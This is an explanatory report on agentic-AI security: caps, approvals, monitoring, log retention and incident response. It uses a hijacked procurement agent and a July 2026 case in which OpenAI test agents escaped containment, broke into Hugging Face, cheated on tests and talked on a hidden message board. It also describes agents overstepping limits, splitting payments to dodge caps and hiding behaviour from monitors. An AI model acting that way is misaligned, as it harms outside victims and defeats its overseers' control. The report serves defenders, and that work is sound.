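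Under the lower cap, a person must approve the €4,200 invoice from the earlier example before the agent can pay it. If a quarter of the company's invoices are above €500, staff have to approve ten an hour, and at three minutes each this takes half of one clerk's working time. The eight-hour delay is less of a burden because most suppliers will not notice it, but the company needs an exception for urgent payments. Attackers will try to make their invoices look urgent, so a person should decide which payments qualify.

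The calculation covers only money. A delay in the finance system would not recover a customer list that the agent had emailed to an attacker.

### Irreversible actions and human approval

Operators can make many other actions reversible. An agent can move files to a holding folder instead of deleting them, or hold an email as a draft for an hour before sending it. The joint guidance also recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the operator can return to one that worked. Restoring an earlier version does not undo what the agent has already done to other people.

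The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described news reports of a small case from August 2026, in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant's user got what they had asked for, but the assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The gym could have prevented this by checking permissions in its own system, whatever the assistant attempted.

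Human approval is the usual safeguard for irreversible actions. The agencies want designers or operators to decide in advance which actions need approval, based on their likely impact and whether they can be undone. The agent should not decide this, because an attacker who controls the agent would then control the safeguard too. The NCSC distinguishes between people who approve each action beforehand and people who watch and can step in. With 40 payments an hour, a person watching has about 90 seconds for each one, so stepping in is realistic only if the payments are also delayed.

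Approval works badly when people have to give it often. NIST calls the problem consent fatigue and compares it with an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. In the example above, a clerk approves ten payments an hour, or 80 in an eight-hour day. If one request in 2,000 is false, the clerk sees one about every 25 working days and has little reason to check each request closely, so the company would have a record of a person approving the false payment but little protection against it.

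An attacker who controls the agent may also control the payment summary it shows the clerk, so the approval screen should take the account number and the order from the finance system.

Asking for approval less often also helps. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of planned actions once and the agent needs new approval only to depart from it. The company could also require approval only for payments that are both large and unusual. Some smaller false payments would then get through, but the company can afford them if the cap is low enough.

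### Working without the agent

Any of the measures described so far may stop the agent, but work such as paying suppliers still has to be done. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents keep part of their function when something fails, and that operators plan for failover, a switch to a backup. They do not specifically discuss falling back to manual work, which may be the only option for a company that has to shut down every agent using the same model.

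A fallback needs people. The agent handles 40 payments an hour, or 320 in an eight-hour day. If a clerk can process ten an hour by hand, the company would need four clerks to keep up, and it probably bought the agent to avoid employing them. A more realistic plan is to keep one trained clerk, who could make 80 payments a day, and to decide beforehand which suppliers to pay first. The list of priority suppliers should include the contractor who services the boilers, and staff should be able to open it without the agent.

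Manual skills also fade, especially when the agent is reliable, because staff get less practice. After two years in which the agent has paid nearly every invoice, the clerk who knew the process may have left, and a finance system update may have removed a screen the manual process relied on without anyone noticing. The agencies recommend regular tests of incident response plans, but a meeting to discuss the plan would not reveal the missing screen. The company would learn more by switching the agent off for one morning a month and paying real invoices by hand, although this would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

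### The case for wider use

Keeping agents out of sensitive work also does harm, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in incident reports. For example, invoices go unpaid while a clerk is ill, and known software flaws remain unfixed because nobody has time.

The argument against a strict low-risk rule is strongest in cyber defence, where attackers already use AI to work faster. Defensive agents often need access to sensitive systems, so such a rule would exclude many of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* reports that two industry groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Better Identity Coalition, told NIST that agents are especially useful in cyber defence because of their speed and scale. The groups speak for companies that are adopting agents and have an interest in the outcome. But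 the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* also argues that defenders can do much to realise the potential of agents, even though they can't use AI in the way attackers can.

The rule also overlooks how an agent's limits affect the risk of a task. Suppose the procurement agent saves €150,000 a year. With a cap of €5,000 and no delay, a single six-hour compromise could cost the company eight years of savings. With a cap of €500, the company would still save money overall even with one such attack every year, as long as the extra approvals cost less than €30,000 a year. If it also added the delay, paying invoices could reasonably count as low-risk.

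This reasoning is sound for harms that someone can count and reverse, but not for an agent with access to medical records or a power station's controls, where no cap or delay would make up for a serious mistake. The agencies' cautious rule is the better default for such agents, and for any operator that has not put the limits in place. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reported that the NCSC set a similar minimum in May, saying that an operator should not deploy an agent if it cannot understand, monitor or contain the agent's actions.

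### What operators do in practice

Many operators have not put the limits in place. An EMA survey found that 65% of enterprises had seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026). According to AsiaAI.FYI, 94% of companies in the same survey were confident their agents stayed within scope, but only 32.7% had implemented least privilege. For 29.2%, an agent that exceeded its scope had caused a measurable impact.

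Other surveys from the autumn of 2026 had similar results. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit, which found that only 43% of organisations with agents in the office software Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey in which a quarter of companies were running agents on APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Four in ten had not worked out how those agents should log in. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports that agents built by employees inside sales and project-management software often run on the employees' own credentials.

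These figures are rough because companies reported on themselves and the surveys asked different groups different questions. Syskit and Nudge Security, the firm behind the report Markovic covers, also sell products that address the problems they describe. Still, companies have little reason to understate their own controls, so the true rates of adoption may be lower.

Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off. This is sensible for small, reversible actions, and it avoids consent fatigue. It is harder to defend when the operator cannot check afterwards what the agent did, and only 49% of the organisations could audit every action.

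## Monitoring agents in operation

The loss calculations above assumed that staff stop a compromised agent after six or ten hours. To do that, they must first notice that something is wrong, but only about half of organisations can audit everything their agents do.

Monitoring covers four activities that are easy to confuse. Logging records individual events, such as the procurement agent requesting a €4,200 payment at 10:42. Tracing joins the records of one task, from the supplier's email to the bank transfer. Anomaly detection compares an agent's actions with what the operator expects and raises an alert when they differ. In post-market monitoring, the agent's supplier collects information on how its product performs for customers after the sale. A company can do one of these without the others. For example, it may keep complete logs but read them only after someone reports a problem.

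### Logs and traces

When the finance system refuses a payment, a programmer can find the reason in its code and settings, but to explain a payment by the agent, staff also need the text that the model received. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend keeping as much of that text as possible, along with every read and write of memory, the source of any outside data, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. Some of this exists only while the task runs, so investigators cannot recover it later unless it was saved.

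To make a task traceable, every record of it needs the same reference number. Reid and colleagues also recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier. If a company runs three copies of its procurement agent, a log entry that lists only "the procurement agent" does not show which copy made a payment.

An investigation can still fail if the agent that reads scanned invoices kept no records, or if its records are complete but too long for anyone to find the decisive step. Sometimes no single step is decisive. One agent might round up a quantity, another use last month's price, and a third approve the total because it falls within the usual tolerance. Reid and colleagues conclude that investigators can attribute such an outcome only to the agents as a group.

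Smaller technical faults also make investigations harder. If the finance system's clock is two minutes slow, a payment can appear in the trace before the request that caused it. When an agent operates a screen, the raw log may show only the coordinates of a click, but investigators need to know that the agent clicked "approve".

### What NIST heard from practitioners

In March 2026, NIST published its main work on this subject, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). It draws on three workshops with federal agencies, companies and researchers, and on a review of 87 papers. It sorts monitoring into six categories, illustrated here with the procurement agent.

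| Category | A question about the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still match invoices to orders correctly? |
| Operations | Is it running, and do its connections work? |
| Human factors | Do clerks understand the payment summaries it shows them? |
| Security | Is anyone attacking or misusing it? |
| Compliance | Does it follow data protection law and other rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Do many such agents together harm small suppliers? |

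A company that monitored only functionality and operations could easily miss the false supplier record described earlier, because the agent matched a genuine invoice to its order and paid it promptly.

Workshop participants wanted trusted standards for monitoring. They often did not know what to measure, or what to do when a monitor found an anomaly. They had trouble combining logs from different parts of a distributed system, and they disagreed or were unsure about who should do the monitoring and how often.

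Rao and colleagues set out to document these problems and did not test solutions, so they give no detection rates. Their evidence is also fairly old for this field. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the literature review ended that June, five months before OpenClaw's release.

### Three partial views

On day 38 of the earlier example, the agent paid a genuine invoice into an attacker's account because of a note it had saved from an email. Three organisations handled part of that payment. What each can see depends on its contracts and settings, but the division would typically look like this:

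| Organisation | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The company (operator) | Emails, memory, tool calls and payments | The supplier's own logs, attacks on other companies, and unannounced changes to the model |
| The model provider | The text sent to the model, the model's output, and similar text from other customers | Who owns the bank account, and whether the money arrived |
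| The company's bank | The amount, the destination, a valid authorisation, and other customers' payments to the same account | The invoice, the saved note and the reason for the payment |

The company has the most information, but a supplier's change of bank looks ordinary to any one company. Its bank might notice that nine other customers began paying the same account that week. The provider might find the same sentence about new bank details in many customers' inputs. Together, these clues would make the attack fairly obvious.

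The three have good reasons for rarely combining them. Pratt and Tanjaya, cited by Rao and colleagues, point out that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. A provider's privacy commitments to business customers can also prevent sharing. Workshop participants added that companies have little incentive to report their own incidents. Sharing only a suspicious account number would avoid some of these difficulties, since it reveals much less than a full log.

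The operator's own monitoring can also have gaps. Some employees use AI services through personal accounts, so their employer has no record of what they asked an agent to do.

### Why a hijacked agent looks normal

A hijacked agent can be harder to detect than a thief with a stolen password, who may log in from an unfamiliar country or at three in the morning. The agent runs on its usual computer, uses its own valid credentials and calls its usual tools, so the logs of a hijacked procurement agent appear to show ordinary procurement.

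A detector needs a baseline of normal behaviour and a threshold for how far an action can depart from it. Rao and colleagues list both as gaps in current practice, and say that operators also lack reliable examples of correct behaviour to compare against. Both are harder to set for agents because their normal behaviour varies. For an agent that pays invoices, a tight threshold will trigger an alert for every new supplier, while a loose one will let a false payment of €4,200 pass as an ordinary invoice. The operator also has to update the baseline when the agent's model or memory changes, and may then accept an attacker's gradual changes as normal.

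Harm can also come from a sequence of steps that are all permitted, such as reading a contract and then emailing it to a rival supplier. An agent with 20 permitted actions has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five steps, which is too many for anyone to review. The company can still write rules for the few combinations that matter most, such as one that triggers an alert whenever the agent opens a contract and then emails a new address.

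Such a rule would not have caught the false supplier record, because the harmful steps were 37 days apart and belonged to different tasks. Investigators could trace the payment on day 38 back to the attacker's email only if the log recorded where the saved note came from.

Monitoring is also difficult because a model may behave differently when it is being watched. Rao and colleagues name deceptive behaviour as the one barrier specific to security monitoring. A monitor can read the reasoning that many models write out before they act, but Reid and colleagues warn that this text does not always match what the model then does. They still consider it one of the best sources of evidence, partly because models cannot solve some tasks without writing certain steps down.

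### Nine real alerts in a thousand

Hostile actions are rare, and this causes trouble even for an accurate detector. Suppose a security team watches 2,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, or one million actions in all. Ten of these are hostile. The detector catches 90% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces

- 10 × 0.9 = 9 real alerts
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alerts

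Only nine of about 1,009 alerts are real, or one in 112. In general,

*share of alerts that are real = h × d / (h × d + b × f)*

where *h* is the number of hostile actions, *b* the number of harmless ones, *d* the share of hostile actions that the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags. Because *b* is about 100,000 times as large as *h*, even a tiny *f* produces far more false alerts than real ones. Raising *d* to 100% would add just one real alert a day.

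If each alert takes three minutes to check, the team has about 50 hours of work a day, enough for more than six full-time staff. A company with one such agent would get a false alert every other day and a hostile action about every 200 days. Its clerk would probably dismiss 100 false alerts before the first real one.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the detector's. If it confirms 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, the team gets about eight real alerts and ten false ones a day. However, it also misses about two hostile actions a day instead of one.

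Two models often make the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, for example by comparing the account number with the one in the finance system.

The team can also narrow what it monitors. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are payments or changes to bank details, and these include eight of the ten hostile actions. Checking only those 10,000 would produce about seven real alerts and ten false ones, but would leave the other two hostile actions unmonitored. Or the operators can narrow the agents' tasks, so that normal behaviour varies less and the detector makes fewer mistakes.

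| Arrangement | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, all actions | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Independent second check | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Second check that repeats half of the false alerts | 8.1 | 500 | 1.6% |
| Payments and bank details only | 7.2 | 10 | 42% |
| Narrower tasks that cut false flags to 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| One detector, attackers who adapt to it (10% caught) | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

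The last row is there because a 90% detection rate may be optimistic. Adaptive attackers usually got past the injection detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested. Those detectors classified text instead of monitoring actions, so the results do not apply directly here, but they are a reason to ask any vendor that advertises a detection rate whether the attackers in its test knew about the detector.

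The calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because it measures detection per action rather than per attack. If an attack takes five steps and the detector has a 50% chance of catching each one, it catches at least one step in 97% of such attacks, provided its misses are independent. Tracing makes these detections more useful, because the team can group alerts by task and review five weak warnings about one payment together.

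### The European rules on logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. This covers an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not the procurement agent. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider and the operator monitor the system.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers, the Act's word for operators. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, pass relevant information to the provider, and keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The law firm Mishcon's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces a matching log-retention rule for providers. Both rules cover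 only logs that the party controls. If the recruitment agent calls a tool that another company runs, the provider and the deployer may both lack that tool's logs.

Providers must also carry out post-market monitoring. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, this lets them improve their systems and correct problems in time, including problems in systems that keep learning after sale. Where relevant, they must analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which for the recruitment agent could include applicants' own agents. The provider may struggle to get data on those agents.

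Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the logging rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first logging rules apply, to publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans. Mishcon's *Article 72* still lists the original template deadline of February 2026.

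Pustozerova and colleagues criticise the Act for not explicitly requiring logs to cover tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Article 12 lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end time of each use, so legislators could have been as specific about agents.

Their other criticism, mentioned earlier, is that a slow attack can outlast the logs. To reach back to the start of an attack, an operator needs

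*retention period ≥ time the planted material lies dormant + time until someone discovers the harm*

The false supplier record lay dormant for 37 days. Keeping logs for six months would be enough if the supplier asked about its missing money within four months of the false payment. But suppose the supplier sends one invoice a year, and the attacker plants the false record in January, just after the company has paid. The agent makes the false payment the following January. If the company keeps logs for only six months, it will have deleted its log of the attacker's email the previous July.

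Keeping all logs for years would be costly and might conflict with data protection law. A better rule for agents with memory would be to keep a short record of each memory entry's source for as long as the entry, or anything derived from it, remains in use. The company could then delete most of its logs after six months. The Act appears to allow this, because six months is only a minimum and the retention period has to suit the system's purpose.

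### Privacy, cost and theft

Logs detailed enough to explain an agent's actions also reveal a lot about the people around it. The procurement agent's logs would include suppliers' private messages and show how long each clerk took over each approval. Jenkins and colleagues describe a conflict between traceability and privacy that is most severe in high-stakes work. A medical agent, for example, has to be auditable, but its audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. Even with names removed, times and descriptions of activity can still identify someone.

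Participants in the NIST workshops said that some organisations may avoid monitoring because of its cost. The harness sends the model a longer text at each step, so a log that saves the full text every time stores the early parts repeatedly. If each of *n* steps adds the same amount, the log holds *n*(*n* + 1)/2 portions instead of *n*, or 210 instead of 20 for a 20-step task. The company can avoid most of this duplication by storing each portion once and recording which ones the model received at each step, but staff time is harder to save.

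Logs are also worth stealing because they bring together emails, contracts and bank details. A poorly designed harness may write passwords or tokens into them too. An attacker who copies the logs gets all this without having to deceive the agent.

These are strong arguments for limiting what a company logs and who can read it, but weaker arguments against logging at all. Without logs, a company would have to investigate a compromised agent by asking its suppliers what they had received. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, role-based access, and different retention rules for routine data and evidence. At the procurement company, security staff might see times, tools and amounts every day, while the full text stays encrypted until an investigation requires it. The harness should remove credentials before writing to the log.

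### Testing and protecting the monitor

A week without alerts may mean that nobody attacked or that the monitor has stopped working. Reid and colleagues recommend testing human oversight by slipping known errors into the items staff review and counting how many they catch. If the detector flags 90% of hostile actions and reviewers recognise 60% of those, the company catches only 54%.

Reviewers do worse when they have too much to read, so Reid and colleagues also advise capping each reviewer's workload. When alerts exceed that cap, the company should slow its agents, pause the less important ones or add staff. Alerts help only if somebody acts on them, and people missed warnings before the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face.

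The monitor also needs protection. If it uses a language model, it may read the same hostile email as the agent, and an attacker can include instructions meant for it. A compromised agent might also alter logs to hide what it did. Cryptographic integrity checks can reveal such changes, but not events the agent never recorded, so the finance system and the mail server should keep their own records for staff to compare with the agent's.

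Developers can accidentally weaken a monitor if they use its scores to train the agent. Reid and colleagues advise against this, because it rewards the agent for avoiding detection, and the agent may learn to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect instead of stopping it.

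## Responding to an incident and restoring service

When an alert turns out to be real, the company has to stop the damage, find out what happened and start paying its suppliers again. Staff also need to know what kind of event it is, because different kinds fall under different rules and different teams handle them.

### What counts as an incident

NIST uses the definition of a security incident in US law, which covers any event that without lawful authority endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or that breaks the law or an organisation's security rules. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment.

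NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) introduces two more terms because neither definition is specific to agents that break their limits without anyone directing them to. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that break the limits set on it, although neither its operator nor an attacker directed it to. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. An event can be both a control incident and a security incident. The agencies explain that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a system or its information is the target of a security incident.

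| Event | Security incident? | AI incident (OECD)? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence hidden in an email makes the procurement agent pay a false invoice | Yes | Probably, if the lost money counts as harm to property | No, because an attacker directed the agent |
| The agent splits a €4,200 invoice into nine payments to get round a €500 cap, and nobody told it to | Yes, if this breaks the company's security rules | No, if the company owed the money | Yes |
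| A tampered software package steals the agent's credentials | Yes | Doubtful, because ordinary code did the harm | No |
| A faulty update takes the model provider's service down for a day | Usually not, because nobody acted without authority | Only if one of the listed harms follows | No |

If the finance system had detected the pattern and blocked all nine payments, the second event would have been a near-miss. The agencies have not yet settled how to score severity, so operators must decide for themselves which actions are "significant".

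Other bodies define an incident differently. In Japan, the AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) includes unexpected behaviour that goes beyond what an organisation or society will tolerate, even if it harms nobody, so the split invoice could qualify. In CISA's first exercise on AI incidents, according to SecurityWeek, an event had to disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. A hijacked agent that copies data while working normally might not meet this narrower test.

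Such a table is much easier to fill in after an incident than during one. A clerk who notices nine odd payments cannot tell whether an email caused them, and a service may stop responding because of a faulty update or an intruder. The company should contain the problem first and classify it once there is evidence.

### From the first alert to the restart

In the earlier example, the procurement agent paid a genuine invoice into an attacker's account on day 38 because of a false note in its memory. Suppose the company's bank phones on day 40 to say that several customers have started paying the same new account. The response could go like this:

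1. **Detect and confirm.** A clerk phones the supplier on a known number and learns that it has not changed banks.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Staff freeze the agent's pending payments and cancel its tokens for the finance system and the mailbox.
3. **Isolate.** They cut the agent's links to other agents and shared folders, but leave its machine running.
4. **Preserve evidence.** They copy the agent's memory, current context, skills, settings and logs, and record which model version it was using.
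5. **Remove poisoned memory and tools.** They delete the false note and everything the agent derived from it, along with any skill or tool added since day 1 that nobody can vouch for.
6. **Restore.** They load a clean copy of the memory, issue new credentials and rerun the invoice tests. They also send the attacker's original email to a test copy of the agent.
7. **Resume.** A named manager decides when the agent may pay suppliers again.

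The order of the second, third and fourth steps is a compromise between preserving evidence and cutting off the attacker. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends capturing evidence before isolating an agent. On Google Cloud, removing a compromised agent identity means deleting the running agent, so doing this first may lose any evidence that existed only while it ran. But the attacker keeps their access while staff copy files. Freezing payments first avoids most of this conflict, because it stops the most expensive harm without destroying evidence.

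The fifth step differs most from usual practice. After an ordinary break-in at the finance system, staff would delete the intruder's program and patch the flaw. Kovrr, a cyber-risk company, argues that a misbehaving agent leaves no malware to delete and nothing that persists. A search for the typical traces of an intruder also finds nothing, because the agent used valid credentials. Kovrr's claim is true of many one-off injections but not of every incident, since a planted memory does persist and staff can delete it.

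Deleting the note does not make the model harder to deceive. The company cannot retrain the model, and the provider will not do so within hours. The company can switch to a more resistant model, but then it has to test what is effectively a new agent during an emergency. Usually the quickest repair is to remove the ability the attacker used, here by making the finance system reject any account number not already on file. This blocks one route of attack, but the model can still be deceived.

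Kovrr is more convincing when it describes recovery as mainly a matter of repairing data. The affected company has to compare every payment since day 1 with the account numbers on file. It also has to find out which other agents received the false number, because any of them could pass it back after the clean-up.

### The cost of stopping the agent

Isolating the procurement agent is harder to recommend than isolating a laptop, whose user can borrow another. Without the agent, the company's one emergency clerk can pay only 80 of the 320 invoices that arrive each day, which leaves 1,200 unpaid after five days.

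When the agent returns, the company will want to clear this backlog quickly. If the agent runs for 16 hours a day instead of eight, it can pay 640 invoices a day and catch up in just under four days. But it would then be working at twice its normal volume, partly at night, right after a compromise. A manager from outside the department with the backlog should therefore decide on the restart.

Returning the agent to service in stages is safer. At first, the agent might prepare payments while people approve all of them. At three minutes per payment, this takes 16 hours of staff time a day, which two clerks could manage for a week or so. The agent could then make small payments alone, and people could go back to approving every payment if a test fails.

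### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

The best-documented test of such a response came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills in a closed test environment. Agents left that environment and looked for the test answers by breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, so it was a control incident at OpenAI as well as a security incident at Hugging Face.

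OpenAI published a technical report in August that gives most of the dates below.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network | Staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
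| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal server fail | Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control, took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked credentials |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
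| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert | Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | The two companies matched their evidence | OpenAI began containing the incident, and announced its role the next day |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. The monitor had worked, but people made the wrong decision about its alert. The mistake is understandable because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

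The response of 5 July is more instructive because it was good by ordinary standards. Staff preserved evidence, revoked credentials, rebuilt the server and reported the flaw to the server's developer. But the agents were back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed, because the same models were still looking for ways to cheat on the same tests. The leaders in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded that alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intend, had failed as much as security had.

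### How the companies established responsibility

Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and initially said that the model behind them was unknown. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how its staff investigated with help from GLM 5.2, an open model. Other organisations should decide in advance which model to use for such an investigation, in case they cannot trust or reach their usual one.

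OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face only while investigating its own alert of 19 July. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the files they had preserved and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just traced to its agents.

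Neither company could easily have proved this alone. The match came four days after Hugging Face's announcement, even though the companies had been in contact since the second day. If OpenAI had wiped the affected systems on 19 July to contain the problem faster, it might have destroyed its half of the evidence.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37. The delay of five and a half hours was harmful because at 14:43 the agents started reading 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. In the hours after 17:37, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

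Even then, stopping everything took days. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another copy still running. An operator can't reliably shut everything down without a complete list of what is running.

### What outside investigators added

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. Two of its staff worked with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI had also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings, while METR and Redwood examined what the agents had written as they worked and how they had cooperated.

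*The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous online explainer, summarises the data on 1,206 agents, about 700 of which showed signs of taking part in the attack. At least 20 questioned in writing whether they should take part in this or other cheating, and three considered warning a person, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried to. An operator therefore should not count on one agent to report another, however many are present.

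This kind of evidence complements server logs, which show what an agent did but seldom why. It has limits, since OpenAI facilitated the review and METR describes it as brief in its title. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, also reports criticism that AI companies rely too heavily on a few small research organisations instead of established incident-response firms. The two kinds of organisation have different skills, and OpenAI used both in this case.

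### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The most important change for incident response is that OpenAI expects on-call teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also building a system that stops a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

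The rule reverses the burden of proof. After the alert of 19 July, it would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before the agents began reading the secrets. It might not have helped on 27 June, because staff had an explanation for the alert. The rule's effect depends largely on whether staff can call an alert a false alarm once they know which test caused it, or only if the test was meant to do what triggered the alert.

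OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too optimistic for the next incident, because the company now knows what this one looked like. OpenAI also plans to change who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Those changes may matter more than the monitoring, because the people who received the alert in June judged that the test could go on.

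### The practices of October 2026

Johnson reports that Anthropic, Google and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed cases in which models left test environments and broke into real organisations' systems that summer. On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten voluntary practices, divided into five stages. The first seven cover everything up to the restart, and the last three deal with telling victims, governments and the public.

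**Prepare (practices 1 and 2).** Operators should limit agents' access and network connections, confine communication between agents to intended channels, and run each task on a machine that they discard afterward. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend looking for places where an agent could leave something that outlasts a task, and assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit configuration errors. Operators should have a written policy for responding to defined scenarios and software that enforces it automatically. Staff need severity scores and regular drills, and outsiders need a way to report an agent that they find in their own systems.

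**Detect (practices 3 and 4).** Operators should monitor for unexpected activity, and test and protect the monitors. According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress that leading developers now do almost exactly that, because their agents produce more data than people can read.

Practices 5 and 6 cover incident response. Operators should collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity. Shutdown policies should state in advance when to take a model or a test offline.

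To recover from an incident (practice 7), operators should verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. Once executives know the risks, they should take part in decisions to pause or restart agents.

The seventh practice addresses the weakest point of OpenAI's response, its decision in early July to resume testing two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server. Involving an executive would have helped only if somebody had also explained the message board. The recommended channel for outside reports could have shortened the four days it took to connect the two investigations.

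The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although they say the practices may also suit other operators. Some of the practices would need adapting. The procurement company could run each task on a fresh machine, but its agent needs to keep its memory between tasks, and an attacker's note can persist there. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the agencies' document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The document's first seven practices are indeed mostly about the organisation whose agents misbehave.

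### Less time for people to decide

A 30-minute rule works only if 30 minutes is soon enough. In November 2026, a CISA alert called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) links the alert to increasingly widespread AI-driven attacks on government agencies and critical infrastructure.

The FBI's guide for defenders, *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, reports that, by one security firm's count, criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. It also reports that in the fastest quarter of the intrusions another firm investigated, attackers began stealing data within 72 minutes. Both figures cover only the firms' own cases, and not all the attackers used AI.

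The time left for a person can be written as

*time to decide = time until serious harm − time to detect − time to carry out the response*

Suppose serious harm begins when an intruder reaches a second system after 29 minutes. If detection takes 10 minutes and cancelling the credentials takes 5, a person has 14 minutes to decide. If attackers become twice as fast, harm begins after 14.5 minutes, which leaves no time to decide because detection and cancellation still take 15.

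The FBI advises making response decisions before an incident. An organisation should settle which protections act automatically, who may act without asking permission, and which decisions stay with the person responsible for the service. It can start with one important service and check after each test that customers can still use it.

An operator can also lengthen the first term. The eight-hour delay on payments discussed earlier does this, however fast the attacker is.

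### Narrower and faster responses

Automatic responses are more acceptable if they stop only the part that has gone wrong. This is the main idea of Japan's approach. Its AI Safety Institute judges a system by its observability (how well staff can see what it is doing and why) and its controllability (how well they can limit the damage without stopping everything). Staff who can control a system but cannot see the cause of a problem tend to shut down far more than they need to.

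The institute illustrates this with a hypothetical factory, where a planning agent reads a report containing hidden instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night. In the bad version, the model's developer insists the model is normal, the company that supplied the agent blames an unexpected command, and the factory never finds the cause, gives up on the agent and goes back to manual work. In the good version, software detects the abnormal command in the logs and blocks that shipment while other operations continue.

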